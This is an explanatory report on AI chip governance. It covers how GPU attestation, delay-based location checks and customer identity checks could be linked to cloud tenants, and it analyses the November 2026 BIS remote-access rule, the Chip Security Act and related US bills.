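# Linking Chip Attestation and Location Checks to Verified Cloud Customers

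## What would linking chips to customers prove?

AI accelerators are chips built for training and running AI models. Many organizations that use them rent them from cloud providers. A current accelerator holds a secret key for signing messages, and the signature lets a distant party verify the chip's manufacturer. The time a signed answer takes to arrive also limits how far away the chip can be. Neither check identifies the renter, so some proposals for regulating AI would link both checks to a verified customer identity and a signed record of how much computing the customer did. A regulator could then confirm facts that it now learns mostly from companies' own reports.

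Researchers call this kind of confirmation verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) defines it as a regulator, treaty body or auditor confirming claims about the use of computing power "without necessarily requiring direct access to proprietary model details". The qualification matters because AI companies guard their code, data and models closely and would resist any scheme that opened them to inspection.

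### From the designer to the tenant's own users

Several companies can be involved in renting out a single chip. Datasection (2025), a Tokyo-listed company, announced in July 2025 that it had procured 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a cluster in Osaka. Nvidia designed the chips, and Giga Computing, a Taiwanese server builder, supplied them in 625 servers of eight chips each. Datasection, the provider, rents out the capacity. The industry calls newer providers like it neoclouds. Another company may own the building. Datasection's Sydney cluster uses a data center of DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a property trust, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

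Almost all of Datasection's revenue from AI clusters, ¥30.5 billion in the year to March 2026, came through an intermediary, a Tokyo firm named NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud companies but doesn't name it, citing a duty of confidentiality. The Financial Times and other outlets have reported that the customer is Tencent, the Chinese technology group, which Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied. A cloud company has its own customers, so the person using one of these chips may be a further step or two away.

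Other chips reach the data center less directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three sales channels. Some buyers order from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world.

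The Wall Street Journal reported a second chain of sales. According to PC Gamer's summary, Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of them for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat bought the racks after Aivres had helped it secure a Shanghai startup, INF Tech, as a client. Tom's Hardware gave the total as 2,300 chips and reported that, in lawyers' view, the arrangement was legal at the time. The chips would have passed both an authenticity check and a location check, because they were genuine Nvidia chips in Indonesia with an Indonesian owner. The only detail relevant to an export-control official would have been the name of the tenant (the account holder to whom a provider allocates chips).

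Companies in the chip supply chain know less about one another when more intermediaries separate them. Nvidia knows its direct customers, three of which made up 54 percent of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026. For indirect customers, it gives investors estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources. It estimates, for example, that one AI company contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, reports $42.3 billion in sales to customers headquartered in Taiwan. The company estimates that 76 percent of the data-center part of those sales was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Such figures are adequate for investors, but nobody could use them to find a particular chip.

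A server builder knows who ordered its machines and where it shipped them, and a reseller knows the next buyer. US law does not require either of them to find out much more. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. However, an exporter must ask questions when a transaction looks suspicious, and it may not deliberately keep itself ignorant.

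The data center's landlord knows whose racks draw the power. The cloud provider knows which account holds which chips, for how long, and who pays. If the account belongs to an intermediary, the provider's records may not go beyond that intermediary. The cloud customer knows its own users but sees little of the hardware. Unless the provider passes on technical evidence, the customer has to rely on the provider's word for where the machine came from and where it is.

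### Signatures, certificates and attestation

That evidence relies on public-key signatures. A computer generates two matching numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, which is a string of digits that matches only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the match, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. The scheme is designed to prevent anyone without the private key from producing a valid signature.

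A public key is an anonymous number until a certificate links it to a name. The certificate is a statement, signed by someone the checker already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular device or company. For a chip, the manufacturer signs the certificate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, drawing on a RAND report, describes keys that Nvidia fuses into its H100 chip at manufacture. Such a key stays with the chip for life, no matter who owns or rents it.

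Remote attestation combines the two. The checking service, or verifier, sends the chip a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip collects claims about itself, including measurements (short digests of its firmware and settings). It signs the claims and the nonce with its device key and returns them with the manufacturer's certificate. The verifier checks the certificate and signature, uses the nonce to confirm that the response is not a replay of an old one, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, adds that the verifier must have something to grant or withhold, because attestation changes nothing if the results are only logged and nobody reads them.

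A valid signature shows which key signed a claim, but the claim can still be false. A firmware fault could make a chip misreport its state. Someone who extracted the private key could impersonate the chip from anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies key extraction as the main security problem for proving location.

Attestation also developed to serve cloud customers rather than regulators. The Trusted Computing Group describes customers who want continuous proof that their provider's machines are genuine and run the right software. It suggests that providers show them a few signals, such as the vendor, serial number and software version. These signals describe the machine, but a regulator needs information about the customer, which the machine does not hold.

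### Know-your-customer checks

Information about customers would come from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. In a KYC check, a company establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is among the works that propose extending these checks to large cloud providers.

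Chip exporters already do a modest version of the check. They collect a name, an address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with a local business register. For high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald would add the full ownership structure up to the beneficial owners, the names of directors and large shareholders, the intended use, the location of the computing facilities, and a declaration that the use is neither military nor related to weapons of mass destruction. The exporter would then screen all the names against US government lists of restricted parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, now requires data centers to look into their customers' ownership too, under its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

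A KYC check results in a person's or a program's judgment about documents, many of which the customer supplied. Customers can use shell companies to evade it, and a screening service with stale ownership data will miss them. The check also covers the customer at only one point in time. Avellar and Grunewald regard their enhanced check as a screen before export and say that it cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. The check's file names a company but doesn't include the device key that appears in an attestation report, and the report doesn't name the company.

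### Four claims and their evidence

To stop relying on company reports, a regulator would have to establish that a chip is genuine, that it is in the stated place, that a known party is using it, and that it did a stated amount of work. Proving one of these does not prove the others.

Authenticity has the best technical support, but export enforcement makes little use of it so far, and inspectors look at serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 indictment alleging that three men linked to Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and prepared for inspection by filling a site with dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Because a dummy cannot sign a nonce, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation.

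However, a chip can send its signature over a network, so one that answers correctly could be in another country. To locate chips, regulators now rely on export filings, owners' declarations and occasional visits. The filings show how much a company has shipped over the years but, for most sites, not what is there now. The proposed replacement is a delay-based location check, in which trusted landmark servers at known places time the chip's signed answers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method can work only on installed and connected chips, so it cannot locate those still crated in a warehouse.

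Identifying the user depends almost entirely on trusting companies. The provider (or the exporter, in a sale) does the KYC check, keeps the result and decides which customers to flag. To tie that result to hardware, the provider would also have to sign a record stating which chips it allocated to which account, and for what period.

Providers and their customers also calculate the amount of work themselves. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Avellar and Grunewald multiply a chip's peak operations per second by the share of that peak actually reached (utilization), the seconds of activity, and the number of chips. Datasection advertises more than 100 exaFLOPS, or 10²⁰ operations per second, for its 5,000 chips when they work with very short 4-bit numbers. If they ran for 30 days at an assumed utilization of 40 percent,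 they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 percent, they would perform half that. Training generally uses longer numbers, which the chips process more slowly, so the total for a real run would be lower. An outsider can look up the peak speed and might be able to count the chips, but utilization and active time come from the provider's logs. Where a provider cannot measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or infer one from power consumption.

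| Claim | Evidence proposed | What it mostly rests on today |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Signature from the device key, with the manufacturer's certificate | Serial numbers and paperwork, though the technical proof exists |
| It is in a stated place | Response delay to landmark servers | Owners' declarations, shipping records, occasional inspections |
| A known party is using it | Identity check plus the provider's allocation record | The customer's documents and the provider's or exporter's word |
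| It did a stated amount of work | Signed usage record | Logs and estimates that the provider or customer compiles |

Even if all four pieces of evidence are good, they establish a link only if they refer to the same chip over the same period. In practice, the allocation record and the usage record must both list the device key that answered the landmark server, and the account in the allocation record must be the one whose owner passed the identity check. A regulator could then say, for example, that genuine chips with these keys were within a certain distance of Osaka throughout March, that the provider had assigned them to a particular company's account, and that they performed no more than a certain number of operations. If the company was an intermediary, the regulator would have only the intermediary's name.

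### Three uses for the same evidence

How much each claim matters depends on the rule a government is trying to enforce. Export control focused first on where chips are. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It recommended software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. That proof helps a lot against smuggling, even without any customer's name, but it does nothing against remote rental, where the chips never leave the approved country and the government needs to know who the tenant is and who owns the tenant.

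Oversight of large training runs is mainly concerned with who the user is and how much computing they use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would require identity checks, a project description and identity-linked logs for customers above a set threshold of computing, and would reserve the largest amounts for approved users. Location matters to a regulator with this aim mainly because it determines whose law applies. The regulator also needs each customer's total across providers, since a developer could divide its work among several and stay below the threshold at each.

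International agreements on AI make the hardest demands. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating party is a well-resourced state, and that governments are heavily involved in AI development themselves. Under those assumptions, a tenant's name adds little, and a complete account of chip use matters more. In the "compute accounting" that they describe, a data center records what its chips did, lets the other side test the record, and argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go beyond the quantity of compute and discuss chips that sign certificates of the work itself, for instance that a given model came from given code and data. They acknowledge that such certificates do not cover undeclared clusters.

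Export controls and treaties also need different standards of proof. Avellar and Grunewald consider an export-control mechanism worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can still get through, whereas one hidden cluster might be enough to ruin a treaty. They nevertheless see export control as a place to try out methods for later agreements. That seems right for the keys, registers and landmark servers. It's less obvious that trust in them would carry over, because a Chinese inspector checking an Nvidia chip would have to accept a certificate signed by an American company.

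## What do current rules and bills require?

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted the sale of powerful AI chips to Chinese companies but not the rental of the same chips abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips in Indonesia that it would have needed a license to buy. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. Congress is also preparing to vote on the Chip Security Act, a bill about locating exported chips.

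### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is an interim final rule, which means BIS put it into force before collecting comments, which it is accepting until January 19, 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than itself, with writing the text.

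Under the rule, a company needs a license to export advanced AI chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The customers are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. BIS decides on applications case by case. It calls the requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies from these countries already needed a license to receive such chips anywhere in the world.

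The rule's license requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or its use changes abroad. This is narrower than the account by the news site AIAIAI.FYI, in *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley notes that BIS has not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud services. If a Texas data center buys a chip domestically, the chip has never left the country, so a Chinese company that rents it remotely from Shanghai appears to fall outside the rule.

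When a data center abroad starts supplying a Chinese tenant above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license, even if the data center bought the chips before signing the tenant. Morrison Foerster adds that this also applies to a company that had no part in the original export. Foreign server builders cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of US content.

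In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty, and officials can infer it from deliberate ignorance. The test applies at the time of each transaction. A server builder that ships to a neocloud with no Chinese customers should therefore be safe even if the neocloud signs one the following year. The neocloud would then need the license.

To keep sellers and providers from not asking who owns or controls their customers, BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This search is broader than the license requirement. For example, if a Singapore company has a Chinese minority shareholder, the provider should find the shareholder, but whether the provider needs a license depends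 on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

BIS frames the rule's duty as research into customers, and a provider could apparently meet it without collecting any technical evidence, such as attestation reports, location check results or signed allocation records. An official who wanted to know how much computing power a Chinese customer had received would start from the provider's own records.

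Under the rule, a sale like the one to Indosat in the previous section would now need a license if the Shanghai client's share of the chips exceeded the threshold. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the Japanese address of Datasection's intermediary would not by itself exempt the Osaka cluster. If the unnamed customer is Tencent, as news outlets have reported, the cluster needs a license.

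Operators of clusters like these, which were already running when the rule came out, have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That penalty would hurt a provider that wants to buy more chips, but its effect on one that doesn't is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable", and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give providers a fair reason to contest them. The commercial effect was quick. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by December 5.

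One exception depends on what the customer does with the chips. No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these a smaller threat to national security. Since a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, the provider cannot tell from the hardware or the customer's name whether the exception applies. A large Chinese internet company may well run both, so the provider would have to rely on the customer's description or monitor the work.

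The rule also now requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new country-specific license requirements.

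These measures do not completely ban Chinese access. BIS used to presume that it would deny licenses for certain chip exports to China and Macau, but in January 2026 it switched to reviewing them case by case under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It now also reviews rentals above the threshold case by case.

### The threshold in chips

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000 would take 758 H100s, which would need 95 eight-chip servers.

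Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold when the chips are newer. Nvidia's specification lists an eight-chip B200 server at 72 petaFLOPS, or 72,000 trillion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, which doubles a chip's nominal speed by skipping certain zeros. TPP excludes sparsity, so the server's speed falls to 36,000 trillion, or 4,500 trillion per chip. Multiplying 4,500 by 8 bits gives each B200 a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. Datasection's 5,000 chips in Osaka total 180,000,000 TPP, or 15 times the threshold, and a customer with 7 percent of that cluster would exceed it.

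For any chip, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A customer just below the threshold could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, assuming 40 percent utilization. The rule doesn't count those operations, because TPP measures only how fast the hardware can work. A Chinese company therefore appears to exceed the threshold if it rents 800 H100s for a week, but not if it rents 700 for three years.

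It is also unclear which customers' chips a provider has to add together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese startups each rent 300 H100s in the same data center. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they have 14.2 million, which is over it. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to supply to an entity, which would leave each startup under the limit. Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest, which suggests that the firm expects them to count as a group. It also lists the method of aggregation as a key issue for comments, so it evidently doesn't consider the question settled.

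How BIS counts rentals affects how easily customers could evade the rule. If it counts each entity separately, a large corporate group could spread its rentals over several subsidiaries, unless BIS treats all companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer. Adding up all such customers' rentals prevents this, but it makes a provider's legal position depend on the combined activity of unrelated customers.

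A provider must also add up its "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This stops a provider from splitting one large cluster across two buildings and counting each separately. The requirement would not seem to cover a customer that rents from unconnected companies. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of three such providers would have 33 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold, but no provider would have supplied more than 12 million or necessarily known about the others.

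### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips themselves. A July 2025 draft, which the House Rules Committee posted as *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers the AI chips and computers in the main export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, and related products in other categories. The secretary of commerce could narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centers.

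An earlier text of the bill gave the secretary 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms" on covered products before they go abroad. The July draft extends this to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the longer period in the version it approved in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

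The draft allows several kinds of "mechanism", not all of them inside the chip. Two are a delay-based location check through a trusted landmark server and a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. A company headquartered in the United States could instead periodically certify that it still has all its chips under secure control, if the secretary is satisfied that the certification is verifiable. The secretary may also accept any other method that establishes location "with significant confidence". The certification option matters because the largest US cloud companies operate many data centers abroad, and the regulator might continue to rely mainly on these companies' own reports about their chips.

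Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is still sound, as the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose among the methods, so the law's value would depend heavily on that choice. The industry has opposed the bill, although Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

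A company that holds an export license or other authorization must promptly notify BIS if it obtains "credible information" that a chip is somewhere other than the place listed in its application, that someone has diverted the chip to a different user, or that someone has tampered with the chip or its location check. The draft does not require the company to look for such information. That makes the location check more important, since it could supply the information even if the company does not look for it.

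The draft gives the secretary a year to assess possible stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms (called "secondary" in an earlier text), including their cost, their effect on chip performance and how easily someone could defeat them. If the secretary found any appropriate, exporters would have to adopt them within two years of the assessment, perhaps by the end of 2029. At one stage, the drafters' list of methods to study included workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip is computing.

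The bill states that nothing in the Act directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location checks built into the hardware. Accounts of the bill sometimes mention a ban on kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, but the Act would not forbid the secretary to require them under some other law, or Nvidia to add them voluntarily.

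The Act covers where chips are, not who rents them. The provision closest to identifying customers allows, but does not require, the secretary to keep a record of covered chips with "the location and current end-user" of each. The draft does not define "end-user", which in export control normally means the party that receives and uses the goods abroad. For a rented chip, that would usually be the cloud provider. The duty to report a chip's diversion to a different user has the same limit. If a neocloud in Malaysia rents its licensed chips to a Chinese laboratory, it still has the chips in the approved building and is still the user named in the application.

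Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, may have tried to widen it. His June 2026 amendment for the House defense bill proposed assessing mechanisms that would show whether someone had "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. The committee's version from March refers only to illegal diversion. If the final law included "accessed," the Commerce Department would have a reason to study remote use as well as location.

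### The bill's progress through Congress

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the bill-tracking entry *HR-3447-119*. Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the House and Senate versions of the act as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item Senator Banks's office posted in July, reported that the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply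 chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation then urged House leaders to keep strong chip controls in the final text.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill, and Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. As of December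 4, the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law, and the final wording on deadlines and mechanisms could still differ from the 2025 and March 2026 versions.

### Two measures aimed at the user

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access, so that BIS could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network without first determining that an export had occurred. That could cover the Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate has apparently not voted on it, and it was not among the three measures in the July plan for the defense bill. The November rule has made the bill less urgent, though a clear grant of authority would help BIS if a provider challenged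 the agency's change of position in court.

The bill would give BIS authority but would not itself specify how providers must identify customers. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring US companies that rent out servers and other computing infrastructure to run customer identification programs. A provider would have had to collect a prospective customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and determine whether the customer or its beneficial owners were foreign. It would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same. It would also have had to report to BIS when a foreign customer used its services to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity.

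The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from January 2021 on cyberattacks and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the second in January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule, and the proposal has apparently gone no further. It would have applied to US providers wherever the customer's chips were, including in the United States, which the November rule does not seem to cover. But it would not have required providers to record which chips a customer had used.

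### Which duties meet

The measures divide up the facts that a regulator would need as follows.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Place | Identity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 BIS rule | In force | License for chips going to five named countries | Headquarters and ultimate parent of a data center's customers | More than 12,000,000 TPP supplied |
| Chip Security Act | Close to passage in the defense bill | Location check, audit or company certification | Optional record of each chip's end-user | None |
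| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | None | Foreign persons who use chips remotely | None |
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | Apparently dormant | None | Verified identity of foreign cloud customers | Report on large training runs |

Only the November rule makes a legal duty depend on both identity and quantity, which it defines as hardware capacity. The provider establishes both from its own files. Some laws on AI developers use the number of operations in a training run, but they rely on the developers' reports and do not tie that number to particular chips.

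If the Chip Security Act passes, US law will include a technical check on chips' locations and a documentary check on customers, but nothing will require the two checks to refer to the same chips. BIS might learn from a landmark server that a particular H100 is in Kuala Lumpur, and from a provider's due diligence file that a Chinese company rents 500 H100s there, but still not know whether that chip is one of the 500. The secretary's optional record is the most likely place to link the two checks. To link them, BIS would have to list each chip under its device key, treat the tenant as well as the provider as an end-user, and require providers to report each change of tenant. The July 2025 draft would let the secretary demand information for the record from license holders, but a provider that bought its chips through a reseller may not hold a license.

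## What can a data-center GPU prove about itself today?

A government register of exported chips, listed by device key, would be useful only if officials could later have each chip prove that it holds its key. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs can do this. In July 2023, Nvidia opened its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks the proofs, for the H100. The company designed the system for customers who want to process private data or run valuable models on machines that other people control. According to Nvidia, attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware, the software built into the device.

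### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. The most detailed public account is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University pieced it together from Nvidia's papers, patents and open-source code, and from experiments on H100s.

The process relies on the chip's device key, which is never exposed to any software, firmware or host system, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The GPU signs its reports with a key from a second pair, the attestation keys, rather than with the device key. At startup, it measures certain hardware security settings, derives the attestation keys from the measurements, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for the new public key.

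A customer who wants to check the GPU runs a verifier, normally inside a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer on a shared server). The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device key. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, supplies those for the Nvidia authority that provisioned the chip, for the chip model, and for Nvidia's root authority, on which the rest of the chain depends. Because an attacker might have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy. It checks every signature in the chain and queries Nvidia's online revocation service to see whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates.

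The verifier then asks for a report and sends a nonce, which is 32 bytes long in Google Cloud's customer guide, *Confidential VM attestation*. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each covering one component. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's startup firmware.

The verifier uses those version numbers to download Nvidia's matching lists of approved reference values. Nvidia signs these lists too, and the verifier checks the signatures before comparing the lists with the report. If any digest is not among the allowed values, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, customers can either send the evidence to NRAS for this comparison or use a local verifier.

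In confidential-computing mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as "ready", which the customer can do after a successful check. Nvidia's software does not do this automatically, but users can do it by hand (Nvidia, 2025). This suits a customer protecting its own data. It would not stop a customer who wanted to use a GPU that had failed the check.

### What the result contains

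NRAS returns its findings as signed tokens in a standard internet format. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the format describes one overall token for the request and a detailed one for each device. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the current version's 31 fields for each GPU. The main ones are as follows.

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Hardware model, unique device number, firmware maker's number |
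| Freshness | The nonce, and whether it matches the one in the GPU's report |
| Certificates | Expiry date, validity, revocation status and reason for any revocation |
| Software | Versions of the driver and startup firmware, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values |
| Security settings | Whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is on |
| Connections | Physical links to the switches that join GPUs (optional) |

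Intel (2026) publishes a sample attestation result for Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. Each GPU has a 48-digit device number, and the result shows that debugging is off and the measurements match. The certificate chain behind the GPU's report expires on December 31, 9999. Nvidia evidently doesn't expect chips' certificates to expire, so to end trust in a particular chip, it would have to revoke that chip's certificate.

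The token has no field for place, owner, account, workload or amount of work. Apart from the nonce, a B200 could produce the same token in Osaka and in Shanghai, for any tenant, and whether it was idle or training a model. Nvidia learns a little more than it puts in the token. According to the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to NRAS, Nvidia collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. An IP address can roughly indicate location, but it belongs to the computer that contacted Nvidia, which may not be the one with the GPU.

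A token also describes the GPU only at the moment of the check. Nvidia calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event", which is enough for a customer deciding whether to load a secret model. A regulator that wanted to know whether a chip stayed in good order throughout March would need to repeat the check and send a new nonce each time. If the provider or tenant chose the nonce, the regulator could not tell from it whether the token was new.

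### Joining the GPU's evidence to the host's

A program running on the server's main processor, the CPU, sends work to the GPU. In confidential-computing mode, that program runs in a virtual machine protected by a CPU security feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server doesn't have. The virtual machine and the GPU then set up further keys to encrypt the data that travels between them.

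A GPU's report alone does not identify the virtual machine the GPU is serving, or show whether that machine is protected or what software it runs. An operator who controls the host could therefore obtain a valid report from a genuine GPU and run the customer's work in an unprotected environment. According to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and factory settings, but these do not directly cover the driver running on the host. The CPU's attestation has to cover the driver.

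Intel offers a joint check of the CPU and GPU, which it calls composite attestation. The customer's software collects CPU evidence from the protected virtual machine and separate evidence from the GPU, then sends both to a service called Intel Trust Authority. Intel verifies the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns its token, Intel checks the token's certificate and copies the contents into its own signed token, so the customer receives one token covering both processors.

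One request can include up to eight GPUs, so Datasection's Osaka cluster would need a separate request for each server. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel can use a local verifier to avoid some of these failures, but the verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

Google Cloud has customers check the CPU and GPU separately. Depending on the type of virtual machine, the CPU's report is signed by AMD's security processor, Intel's TDX module or software that Google manages. Google's own verification service accepts reports from only one type, which uses an older AMD technology named SEV, so customers using other types have to run their own verifier or find one elsewhere. For the GPU, Google recommends secure boot, which allows only approved drivers to load. It also supplies a tool that can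 collect and verify the GPU's report in separate steps, so a provider could collect the report and send it to someone else to verify.

Google also warns of a fault that can make GPU attestation fail with a mismatch in one measurement record. Fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine clears the fault, but restarting only its operating system does not. A regulator that received this failure from thousands of chips would have to investigate, since either a tampered GPU or a harmless bug could cause it.

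The format of joint results isn't settled either. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is still a draft, written by employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. Until the industry agrees on a format, a regulator that wanted evidence from several clouds would have to handle a different format from each.

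### Which chips and rentals it covers

Nvidia introduced confidential-computing mode on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The mode also works on the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The following summary of the main data-center chips is based on Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its current reference design and its descriptions of related products.

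| | H100 and H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU in a protected virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| Eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine | Yes, with unencrypted links between GPUs | Yes, with encrypted links between GPUs |
| Attestation outside confidential-computing mode | Not in Nvidia's fleet service | Yes, through Nvidia's fleet service |

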